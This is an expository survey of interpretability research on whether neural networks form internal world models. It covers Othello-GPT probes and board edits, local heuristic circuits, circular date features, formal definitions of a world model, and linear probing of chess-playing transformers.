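Othello-GPT's linear board does not show that larger networks store everything as directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for exceptions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. They then grouped similar directions and examined each group as a possible single feature.

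They needed a way to tell a truly multi-dimensional feature from a combination of simpler ones. They didn't count a feature as multi-dimensional if it split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. Some groups of features passed an approximate version of this test. In GPT-2, the activations for the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, as did those for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

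A circle is a sensible way to store days because "two days later" can be the same rotation from any starting day, whereas a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. To test whether models use this circle, the researchers gave them problems such as two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 and Mistral 7B solved 31. The researchers then moved the model's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of 49, so having the shape doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

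Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in the sense that two weighted sums, one for each axis, are enough to read a position on a circle. They object only to the stronger claim that every feature lies along a single direction, though the title of their paper is easy to misread as a rejection of linear probes. Besides dates, they found few clear examples of features that don't, and they could not tell whether others are rare or their method misses them.

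They had also argued that the weekday circle is continuous, since phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation a little toward Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that expressed doubt between two days moved the activation toward the centre rather than around the circle.

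The researchers conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a ring, with nothing meaningful between them. The ring still takes two dimensions, so the finding corrects the account of the circle but does not restore the idea that each feature has a single direction. Weekdays are already separate things, and the researchers leave open whether a continuous property such as colour would behave differently. They also cite 2026 work by Feucht and co-authors, who found that a model can represent cyclic concepts as a circle and still do the calculation another way.

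### Features that stand in relation to each other

The objection that separate directions do not specify which disc is on which square goes back to *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024). In the paper's example, a network that adds a duck vector to a capybara vector represents a duck sitting on a capybara the same way as a capybara sitting on a duck. The paper surveys ways networks might avoid this.

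One is to transform each vector according to its role before adding:

**r** = A**x** + B**y**

Here **x** is the animal on top, **y** is the animal underneath, and A and B are two fixed matrices. In the simplest case, A fills the first two numbers of a list and B fills the last two. If the duck is (1, 0) and the capybara is (0, 1), a duck on a capybara gives (1, 0, 0, 1) and a capybara on a duck gives (0, 1, 1, 0). In a real network the two roles would probably overlap, but a weighted sum can still recover either one as long as the overlap is small.

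This solution would make features harder to find and use. The duck has two directions, A**x** and B**x**, and an automatic search would list them as unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. They could also explain why the direction that best predicts a behaviour is often not the one that best changes it, as several groups have reported, including the lab in its work on truthful answers. Suppose one direction marks the current word as toxic and its echo marks the previous word as toxic. A probe trained on the last word of each prompt, which is usually harmless, might find only the echo. Subtracting the echo would then leave the direction that marks the current word unchanged.

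Other mechanisms might hide information from probes altogether. A network could link an adjective to its noun by giving both the same arbitrary tag, much as a database links two records by an ID number. The tags would differ from sentence to sentence, so a probe for a fixed direction would find nothing. Wattenberg and Viégas present all this as conjecture about idealized networks and call for experiments.

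Lee and colleagues later carried out one on Othello-GPT, where the relation in question is which player's disc is on which square. Ordinary linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. The new probe instead learns a vector for each square, a vector for each state, and a map that turns the activation into a table **B** linking squares to states. Its score for state *c* on square *s* is

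**r***ₛ*ᵀ **B** **f***꜀*

where **r***ₛ* is the vector for the square and **f***꜀* the vector for the state. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, this probe was about 99% accurate and used 56,582 weights, against 98,304 for the linear probes. Lee and colleagues could also multiply out a full-sized version of the new probe and recover almost exactly the directions that the linear probes had found on their own.

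So the linear probes had found real directions but missed the structure those directions share. When plotted, the vectors that the new probe learned for the squares trace out the rows and columns of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a two-dimensional plot of the directions from the 2023 linear probes also places neighbouring squares next to each other and roughly reproduces the grid, which would be surprising if the 192 directions were unrelated.

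## Whether Othello-GPT tracks a board or applies many local rules

Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT's activations contain a board and that changing this board changes the predicted moves. Several findings suggest that the network's method is messier than a programmer's, which would be to replay the game to find the board and then check each empty square for a line of discs that a move there would trap. The network may instead combine many narrow rules, each about a few particular squares, that together give nearly the right board and nearly the right moves.

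### Legal moves before a finished board

If Othello-GPT uses an internal board to work out its moves, it should compute the board before the moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues applied their linear probes after each layer and recorded the first layer at which the probes identified all 64 squares correctly. They also used the network's final step to convert each layer's output into move scores, and recorded the first layer at which the top-scoring moves were exactly the legal ones.

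From about move 30, the model often got the legal moves right before it got the whole board right, and this became more common as the game went on. Because one misread corner may not affect any legal move, the researchers repeated the comparison with looser requirements. They first required only 90% of the squares to be right, then only the squares that make each legal move legal. The model still got the legal moves right first in many late positions.

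Othello-GPT's internal board still affects its predictions late in a game. When researchers edited that board in 1,000 positions after move 30, the predictions fitted the altered board with an average of 0.112 errors, against 1.988 without an edit. A network could do well at this stage with a rougher guide, such as whether a square is empty and what surrounds it, because few squares are empty and placing a disc on almost any of them will trap an opponent's.

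The researchers suggest two explanations. The network may have several circuits for finding legal moves, one of which uses the board, or its early layers may make a quick estimate that later layers refine using the board. The probes become less accurate late in the game. The researchers could not tell whether a shortcut leads the network to use the board less, or whether it relies on a shortcut because it computes the board poorly.

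### A rule about four squares

In summer 2024, researchers in a training program led by Nanda tried to work out how the network computes the board and uses it to predict legal moves. Their best guess was that it uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of independent rules that are usually but not always right.

One of their examples involves the edge square A4 and the next three squares in line with it, B4, C4 and D4. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, the network shifts its reading of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours", meaning belonging to the player who has just moved. D4 is one of the four middle squares, so it always holds a disc. The rule is a sensible guess because a disc placed at the end of a filled line often traps some of the discs in it.

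A neuron in the second layer carries out the rule. A neuron in the first layer suppresses it, and attention heads remove that suppression when B4 appears among the earlier moves. The mechanism doesn't check who owns the discs. If the player who moves to A4 already owns B4, and the other player owns C4 and D4, the move traps nothing along this line because the disc next to A4 belongs to the same player. The rule still pushes C4 and D4 toward the wrong owner. When the rule misfired, the network took longer to settle who owned the squares, but later layers corrected the errors.

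The rule also applies only to this line. A person would state one rule that covers every line on the board, while the network would need at least one more neuron for the same situation elsewhere. The researchers found more signs of this piecemeal method when they followed the probes' readings of individual squares through the first five layers. The readings rose and fell instead of steadily improving, as one would expect if the network were combining many unreliable rules.

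### How much the rules explain

For the step from board to moves, the researchers listed every pattern that makes a move legal. A pattern is a run of the opponent's discs with the player's own disc at the far end. A move to the corner A1, for example, can trap one to six discs along each of three lines, which gives 18 patterns. They counted 1,036 patterns over the whole board.

They then looked for neurons that are active exactly when one of a small group of patterns is present. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons did this with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in three of the later layers covered 75.2% of the patterns. The 1,036 patterns appear to include 76 for the four middle squares, where nobody ever plays. Without them, coverage would be about 81%.

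These percentages measure the share of patterns that some neuron detects, not the share of the network's predictions that the rules would reproduce. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and barely changed the probabilities of other squares. Switching off one in the last layer raised the probability of its move by an average of 15%. The last-layer neurons seem to lower the scores of moves that are scored too high, which makes sense because the network learned from random games to give every legal move the same probability.

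The researchers planned to rebuild the network by hand from such rules but had not done so, and they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* later extended the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the true board. Cao and colleagues reported that neurons that detect trapped lines were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

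Eight layers are too few to replay a game move by move. The network also cannot start from the finished board after the previous move, because that board is complete only around layer 5. By the time attention heads in later layers can read it, the current board is nearly complete too. The network therefore has to build each board from partial information about all the earlier moves. Even someone who chose the weights by hand might end up with many local rules, so finding such rules is weak evidence that training failed to find a better method.

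Local rules can also combine to produce an accurate board. Cao and colleagues took 1,000 positions in which a move flips exactly one disc, and compared that move with another legal move from the same position that leaves the disc alone. The probe's scores for the disc differed by about 14 logits between the two moves, enough to shift its prediction from near-certainty about one owner to near-certainty about the other. The board updated correctly in these cases, but they cover only the simplest flips.

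If Othello-GPT applies many local rules, it should occasionally make illegal moves, and it does. When Cao and colleagues let it play both sides by sampling moves from its own probabilities, 885 of 1,000 games were legal throughout. This fits their appendix, which describes the 7.1% figure for illegal moves at move 58 as the chance that a game has included an illegal move by that point, not the chance of one on that move.

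### Finding board features without labels

A linear probe can only find features a researcher thinks to look for, and black and white turned out to be the wrong labels for the discs. Sparse autoencoders need no labels because they learn their own list of directions, but that list is hard to judge in a language model, where nobody knows which features a good autoencoder should find.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, tested autoencoders on models of chess and Othello. A program can list the facts about any position, such as whether there is a knight on F3, so researchers can check how well an autoencoder's features match them. The team also introduced a training method, p-annealing, which did better on these tests and on older ones that don't use the board.

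Autoencoder results for Othello-GPT vary widely. Robert Huben and co-authors reported in 2024 that their autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features (three states for each of 60 squares). Cao and colleagues later used tests by Karvonen and colleagues to compare eight types of autoencoder on the network, with similar numbers of active features. The F1 score for rebuilding the board from those features ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

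The best of these scores make it unlikely that the board is an artefact of the probes' labels. They don't show how the network computes the board, because a two-step program and a collection of local rules would both produce features such as "D4 is mine".

### Two routes to the same board

Researchers can also test whether a network tracks a board without looking inside the network. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) begin with the weakness of the usual test, which counts how often a network's next move is legal. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without keeping any record of the board.

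Next-move tests have the same weakness in Othello from the first move. White can reply with D3, F3 or F5 whether black opens with E3 or F4, even though the two openings produce different boards. Checking the next move therefore cannot show whether a network distinguishes these boards. Checking a longer continuation can, because F3 followed by F4 is legal after the E3 opening but impossible after the F4 opening, which already fills that square.

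Vafa and colleagues built two measures on this idea. Distinction measures whether a network finds the continuations that are legal on one board but not on another. Compression measures whether it allows the same continuations after two sequences that reach the same board. For example, black E3, white F3, black F4 leads to the same position as black F4, white F3, black E3, and white's only legal moves there are D3 and F5. A network that tracks the board should predict those two moves after either sequence, but one that has learned common sequences might predict D3 after the first and not the second.

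They applied both measures to the two networks that Li's team had trained. The network trained on random games did well on both. The championship network did poorly on both, and when two openings led to the same board, it usually failed to treat them alike. The researchers then replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves. The random-game network still produced almost perfect games however many moves they replaced, while the championship network's games broke down immediately. Earlier tests, which checked whether the top move was legal and whether probes could recover the board, had not shown this difference.

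The researchers found a similar pattern in networks trained on directions for taxi routes in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, and a linear probe could find the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But on compression, the network trained on random walks scored only 0.50 out of 1, and the two trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05. Random routes and random games cover situations that efficient drivers and strong players avoid, so training on them should teach a network more about those situations.

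The size of the training set may matter as much in Othello. Li's team had about 140,000 championship games and 20 million random ones. When Yuan and Søgaard trained seven types of language model from scratch on 200,000 random games, 13.6% to 21.2% of the predicted moves were illegal. With the full set, the rate fell below 0.1%. The championship network's failures therefore can't be attributed to human play alone.

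### What a network assumes in a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is about how a trained network learns a new task. If the network represents Othello games by their boards, it should rely on the board when it generalizes from a few examples of that task.

The researchers trained their own networks on 20 million games, including a 12-layer transformer whose top move was legal 99.9% of the time. They then gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences, and examined its labels for other sequences. No single label is correct for a board the network has not seen, but it should give the same label to the sequence E3, F3, F4 as to F4, F3, E3, because both produce the same board. The researchers repeated this with 100 sets of random labels.

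They scored how consistently sequences with the same board got the same label, and how readily sequences with different boards got different ones. A network needs both, because one that gives every sequence the same label is perfectly consistent and one that guesses each label at random separates the boards perfectly. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on a transformer that started from random weights and had never seen an Othello game. They also trained both versions on three tasks whose answers depend only on the board:

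| Transformer | No Othello training | Trained on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same label | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different boards, different labels | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy: which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy: whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: whether black has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

In the first two rows, learning to predict moves didn't help, and it made the network worse at telling boards apart. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their networks don't use the board when adapting to new tasks, even though the networks' moves are nearly always legal. The last three rows count against a strong version of this conclusion. Counting discs by colour requires knowing which ones have flipped, and the Othello training cut the error on this task from about 25% to about 4%, so the network had evidently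 learned something about the board that it could reuse.

The label scores also depend heavily on the number of labelled sequences. With 10, the trained transformer scored 0.862 for consistency and 0.363 for telling boards apart. With 500, it scored 0.578 and 0.853.

The researchers suspected that the networks group boards by their legal moves, and so would confuse the boards after E3 and F4, which allow the same replies. To test this, they split the second score by whether different boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. The four other types of network they tested also scored lower when the legal moves were the same. Boards that allow the same moves probably also look more alike, which may explain part of the gap.

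In another test, they trained networks to write out the whole board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. Training a network only to predict the next move doesn't reward it for recording discs that don't affect which moves are legal, now or later.

### Agreement between seven models

Yuan and Søgaard support the opposite conclusion, that the networks track a board. They point out that a probe may pick up accidental correlations and does not show how information is arranged across the whole network, so they compare networks instead. If GPT-2, Mistral and others arrange Othello positions in the same way despite their different designs, the arrangement probably comes from the game.

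To compare two networks, the researchers took their final-layer activations for the same partial games and looked for a linear map that turns one set into the other. The supervised version learns the map from pairs of activations for the same position. The unsupervised version has no pairs, so a small additional network tries to guess which model each activation came from, and training adjusts the map until this network can no longer tell them apart. The score is the average cosine similarity between the mapped activations and those of the other network.

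Their abstract reports "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding", but the scores in their results table measure similarity between pairs of networks, not between a network and a board. The unsupervised scores range from 72.6% to 97.2%. A high score shows that two networks represent the games similarly, but they could agree on things besides the board, such as how many moves have been played or which squares are occupied.

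The networks in that table had also learned from only 20,000 games. On random games, networks trained this way predicted an illegal move 26.8% to 37.8% of the time. Bart and Mistral still reached the top similarity score of 97.2%, so two networks can be very similar by this measure when neither has mastered the rules.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the vectors their networks learned for each move. In their examples, the top predicted square's vector was most similar to that of an adjacent square. This is better evidence about the board, but like the grid that Li's team found in its probes' weights, it concerns the layout and not who owns the discs. They also had their networks predict two moves in a row. Even after training on the full set of random games, between 2.8% and 6.2% of the results were illegal, compared with under 0.1% for a single move. A network that reliably tracked the board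 should have predicted the second move almost as accurately as the first.

### Where the disagreement is about facts

Li's and Nanda's teams count something as a board representation if probes can read it and editing it changes the model's predicted moves to match the edited board. The heuristics researchers don't deny that Othello-GPT has one. The rule about A4 pushes the activation along the same "yours" directions that Nanda's probes had found, so the rules are a proposal about how the network computes its board. Whether such a board counts as a world model mostly depends on the definition. The network has a world model if the term means a record of the current state, but nobody has found a compact procedure that works the same way everywhere on the board, if the term requires that too.

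It is not known whether the local rules are the whole mechanism. Someone could test this by building a network from the known rules and checking whether it makes the same mistakes as Othello-GPT in the same positions. It is also unclear how much the late-game predictions rely on the board. Editing the board can change those predictions, but this doesn't show how much the board contributes when the model runs unedited.

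Vafa and colleagues would say a network tracks the board only if it behaves the same way whenever the board is the same. The network trained on random games passes their 2024 test, so they and the Harvard lab largely agree about it. Their 2025 results come from other networks, and nobody has reported the same test on Li's. They disagree most clearly about the championship network. It did about as well as the random-game network on the earlier tests, including the probes, but it treats most pairs of openings that reach the same board differently. A researcher who relies on probes would conclude that it tracks the board, while one who relies on its behaviour would conclude the opposite.

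## What counts as a world model

The two sides in the dispute over Othello-GPT accept most of the same experiments, so they disagree partly over what "world model" means. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a definition that researchers can test by experiment, after watching heated conversations in which it wasn't clear what people were arguing about.

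### Two routes from the world to the model

In the definition, the world, W, is whatever produces the network's input, and an observation function, α, turns a state of the world into an input. The researchers cut the network in two at some intermediate layer. The first part, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns those activations into the output. The model, M, is a simplified description of the world, and two maps lead to it. One, φ₁, takes a state of the world straight to its description. The other, g, reads a description from the activations. The network contains the world model M if the two maps agree for every state *w* of the world:

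φ₁(*w*) = g(f₁(α(*w*)))

The paper's main illustration is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the observation function is a camera, the output goes to the motors, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. Suppose the robot stands three metres from one wall and one metre from another. Someone can measure these distances with a tape measure and write down (3, 1). This direct route from the room to the plan is φ₁. The other route takes a camera picture, runs the first part of the network on it, and applies g to the activations. If that also gives (3, 1), and the two routes agree wherever else the robot stands, the network contains the robot's position on the plan.

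The paper draws this as a rectangle with the input and the activations at the top corners, the world below the input, and the model below the activations. One path from the world to the model goes through the input and then the activations, and the other runs along the bottom edge.

In an experiment, φ₁ supplies the labels and g is the probe, so the equation requires the probe to be accurate. No real network satisfies the equation exactly, and the definition requires only a good approximation, so a network that combines a world model with rules of thumb can still qualify.

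### Why both maps must be simple

Without limits on the maps, every network would count as having a world model. A researcher could apply any function g to the activations and define φ₁ as the output, and the two routes would agree by construction. So φ₁ has to be a description that makes sense independently of the network.

The limit on g guards against the problem critics saw in the two-layer probes. A complicated g might work out the robot's position itself, and its success would then show that the picture contained the position and that the network had not destroyed it, but not that the network had computed anything interesting.

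So the researcher chooses two classes of simple functions in advance. For g, the class might be linear functions, single neurons or very small networks. For φ₁, it might be a standard class of mathematical functions if the world is mathematical, as in modular addition. Otherwise, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest functions that a person can describe. In practice, these are often the judgements of human labelers.

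A neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 meets strict limits on both g and φ₁. They had trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and the value of one neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative as well as any method then available. Here M is the writer's sentiment, g reads a single number, and φ₁ is a labeler's quick judgement of the review.

### Learned, emergent and causal

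A network can satisfy the equation simply because of its data or its task. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model nontrivial if neither is the case, and they state a condition for ruling out each.

The condition about data is that the model must be *learned*, meaning that no map as simple as g leads from the input to M. If g is linear, no linear function of the input may also produce M. Suppose a network's input is a count of how often each word in a large body of text appears near every other word. "Lyon" will often appear near "French" and "euro", and "Osaka" near "Japanese" and "yen", so a weighted sum of the counts can estimate a city's longitude. A probe could then find a rough map of the world in the network's activations even though the network had done nothing to make one.

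Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from the activations of Llama-2. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite this as a case where more work is needed before anyone can call the world model learned. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did some of that work by repeating the probing with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Probes on these vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variation in coordinates, compared with about 88% for Llama-2-7B. Probes on vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which differ for places that share a name, reached 79%.

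Llama-2 was still much more precise, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km for the article vectors. But most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing only from the average position of each country's places explains 96% of the variation. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probes' training, no set of vectors, including Llama-2's activations, located that continent's places better than a guess at their average position. He concludes that a successful probe is not enough to show that a language model has a model of the world, not that Llama-2 lacks one.

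*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a reason such maps appear. How often the names of two places occur together depends mostly on the distance between them, and the same holds for dates. The paper proves that in simple word-embedding models, this pattern is enough to produce curved maps of places and circles of months.

It isn't obvious whether "the data" here means the network's input or a whole body of text. The condition mentions only the input, and the token for "Lyon" contains no information about France; a language model learns that association by training on text. The co-occurrence example, however, concerns the statistics of a whole body of text, and Barenholtz's comparison tests for what was already in the text.

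Data can also contain a model in a less visible way. A swinging pendulum has an angle and a speed, and a network might receive only a series of angles. A probe that found the speed would be less impressive than it looks, because successive angles already determine the speed. The mathematician Floris Takens proved more generally that, under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of one quantity are enough to reconstruct a system whose state has *n* dimensions.

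The condition about the task is that the world model must be *emergent*, which means that no equally simple map leads from the output to M. A network trained to label sentiment would not meet this condition by representing sentiment, since that is unsurprising. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

As with anything a probe finds, the network may not use a nontrivial model that it contains. The model is *causal* if it predicts some aspect of the output, including when researchers alter it. Radford and colleagues fixed their neuron at zero and got negative reviews, then fixed it at one and got positive ones. If *z* stands for the activations and φ₂ for a rule that goes from the model to that aspect, the condition is

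aspect of f₂(*z*) = φ₂(g(*z*))

A world model is *causally complete* if it determines the whole output. A model of sentiment isn't causally complete, because knowing that a reviewer is annoyed doesn't determine the next character. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think nobody is likely to find a complete world model in ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems, they expect at most *local* world models, which work only for some states of the world, such as one kind of story.

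### Othello-GPT, condition by condition

| In the definition | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|
| World | A game in progress |
| Observation function | Writing down the moves |
| Input | The list of moves |
| Activations | The residual stream after a chosen layer |
| Output | Scores for the 60 squares where a player can move |
| Model | The state of each square: mine, yours or empty |
| φ₁ | Looking at the board and noting whose turn it is |
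| g | A linear probe |

The world has to be the whole game, not just the current board, because the observation function must return a single list of moves, and several lists can lead to the same board.

The network satisfies the basic equation, since the linear probes are up to 99.6% accurate. It meets the "learned" condition only in part, because, as Li and colleagues pointed out in 2022, a linear function of the moves can tell full squares from empty ones, so that part of the model was already in the data. A linear function of the moves can't determine who owns each disc, because it gives each move a fixed effect, while the discs a move turns over depend on the rest of the board.

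Untrained networks offer a practical check, and two-layer probes were far less accurate on them than on trained ones. For linear probes with the new labels, Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only 34% to 37% on an untrained network. That baseline is oddly low, since guessing each square's most common state does far better, so it probably overstates how much training added.

The rules of Othello show that the model is emergent. White has the same legal replies to E3 and to F4, so a perfect predictor would produce the same output for both boards, and no function of that output could tell them apart. A real network's scores vary slightly and might contain some trace of the difference, but the task doesn't require them to.

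The edits to the board satisfy the causal condition, though the definition cuts the network at a single layer and the successful edits covered several. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat these as separate edits, each at its own cut. They compare the residual stream to scratch paper, where many layers write the board and many layers read it. That is a reasonable account of a transformer, but the equation describes an edit at one layer, and single-layer edits worked less well.

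Othello-GPT's predictions don't depend only on its internal board. If they did, two openings that reached the same board would always produce the same predictions, but in the network trained on championship games they usually don't. The network trained on random games comes closer to this, but late in the game it often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board.

### Why accuracy is not enough

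Every condition above concerns what happens inside the network, so perfect predictions don't count as evidence of a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a tic-tac-toe program that stores every possible sequence of moves in a table with the resulting board. It would never make a mistake, but it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. They add that arguments in this field are usually about how a system works and whether its performance will carry over to situations unlike those in the test.

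According to Quanta Magazine, the performance of a network that predicts taxi routes in Manhattan collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. Looking inside the network would not necessarily have revealed the problem, because a linear probe could usually find the current intersection. Such a network roughly satisfies the basic equation, so only the further conditions, especially the causal one, could distinguish it from a network that uses its map to navigate.

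### Definitions that include actions

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wanted a minimal set of criteria, so they limited their definition to the current state of the world and left the effects of actions to later work. For the robot vacuum, the network must represent where the robot is, but it doesn't have to be able to work out where the robot would be if the left wheel turned.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting, the main purpose of a world model is to predict the effects of actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, defines the term as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. It traces this usage to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who added a module to a controller and trained it to predict the next input from earlier inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber later popularized the idea in deep learning.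 Designers of such systems build the world model as a separate module, so nobody has to search for it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that this module corresponds to the whole network in their scheme, and that it need not contain a world model in their sense.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) also defines a world model in terms of change, as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from one state to the next, built with limited computing resources. To keep the term from becoming too loose, the team would reserve it for systems that represent a state internally, model how that state changes (including in response to interventions, where relevant), and make testable predictions.

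The sentiment neuron would not qualify, because it only represents a state. Othello-GPT is a borderline case. It represents a state, makes testable predictions, and updates its board after each move it receives, including the discs that the move flipped. But its training never required it to work out the board that would follow from a move nobody has played, which a planner must do to compare moves.

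The team also distinguishes researchers who value a world model for understanding the present from those who value it for predicting the future, and says that understanding should come first, which is close to the Harvard lab's view. A definition that covers actions suits robots and game-playing agents, while one that covers only states is easier to apply to a text predictor that takes no actions.

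*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) offers another formal approach, in which a world model recovers the hidden variables that generated the data. This settles what the model should contain when a theorist has specified those variables, but for ordinary text someone still has to propose them.

### Who decides what is simple

Whether a network meets the definition depends on what the researcher accepts as a simple map and a sensible description. For example, the Othello-GPT network trained on random games does not satisfy the basic equation with linear probes and colour labels, but it does if the researcher changes either the probes or the labels.

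The causal condition does not make up for a poor choice of g, because a spurious model can still pass when researchers edit it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for a closely related framework, causal abstraction. In that framework, a network implements an algorithm if edits to its activations have the same effects as edits to the algorithm's variables. Under fairly weak assumptions, they prove that some map will match any given network to any given algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

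Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models with random weights. These untrained models could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Yet with a flexible enough map, the edits changed the models' outputs as the algorithm predicted 100% of the time. The two-layer probes of 2022 were much less flexible, and they failed on an untrained network. Still, Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to trade for accuracy.

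Allowing only linear maps avoids this result but has no deeper justification. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that some neuroscientists find linear maps too permissive and others too strict. Their own account is relative to a chosen class of maps, and they suggest that the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation, especially how well it predicts behaviour in new cases.

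They also use three criteria for when part of a system represents something: the part carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can be wrong about it. The basic equation and the causal condition cover the first two. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition has no counterpart to the third and treats a wrong board as an error of approximation. Othello-GPT seems to meet the third criterion, since its internal board can be edited to differ from the real one, and its moves then follow the edited board.

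The requirement that people be able to describe the model is even vaguer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg concede that nobody can list every human-interpretable function, and that properties such as "is grammatical" or "is socially toxic" are hard to define formally. Labelers may disagree about these properties, in which case the conclusion about the network depends on which labelers the researchers choose.

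The requirement also makes negative results provisional, because a network might track its world in terms nobody has thought of. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as their language models trained. Researchers could therefore report the simplest map that works for the trained network and for an untrained one, instead of a yes or no that depends on their choice of cutoff.

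## Internal models in chess, image and larger language models

Most of the evidence for world models so far comes from one small network trained on random Othello games. Researchers in the lab and elsewhere have since applied probes and interventions to networks trained on human chess games, images and ordinary text. They found readable representations in every case, but the causal evidence is much stronger in some cases than in others.

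### Chess learned from human games

Nanda's team got poor results when they tried their Othello methods on the championship network, which had learned from human games. This left open whether a network forms an editable board only when it trains on millions of random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), the independent researcher Karvonen suspected that the championship set was too small. Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello set. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had earlier tested what chess-playing transformers know about the board using only prompts, without looking at activations.

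Karvonen's networks learned to predict the next character in chess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64%, counting draws as half a win, against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at a rating of roughly 1300. None of 100 sampled games it played matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

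Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece. To keep the distinction between "mine" and "yours", he trained one set of probes on white's moves and another on black's. On 10,000 new games, the best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained copy of the model. The baseline is high partly because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty.

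For the causal test, he found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's "my pawn" direction for C2 from the residual stream, leaving the list of moves unchanged. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn. He repeated this for 5,000 positions. Without the edit, 40.5% of the moves were legal on the altered board, and the illegal ones were usually attempts to move the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal.

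A network could do fairly well on this test just by avoiding the deleted piece. But after the edit, this network also began moving other pieces onto the square it now represented as empty, for instance a queen from D3 to C2, as it should if it uses its internal board. This lowered the share of its moves that were legal on the real board from 99.9% to 85.4%. The edit also made the network's record of other pawns less distinct.

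In the 8-layer network, editing several layers gave 90.4% legal moves. Editing only the best layer gave 85.5%, and editing only the worst gave 7.7%. Because editing one well-chosen layer works nearly as well as editing several, the chess result is closer than the Othello result to the lab's definition of a world model, in which the edit happens at one layer. Karvonen did not compare the network's predictions after different openings that reach the same position, a test the championship Othello network failed.

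### An estimate of the players' skill

In games between people, unlike random games, moves depend on the players' skill, so a network that predicts human moves should benefit from estimating that skill. Karvonen trained a linear probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the 16-layer network and 69.3% accurate on an untrained copy.

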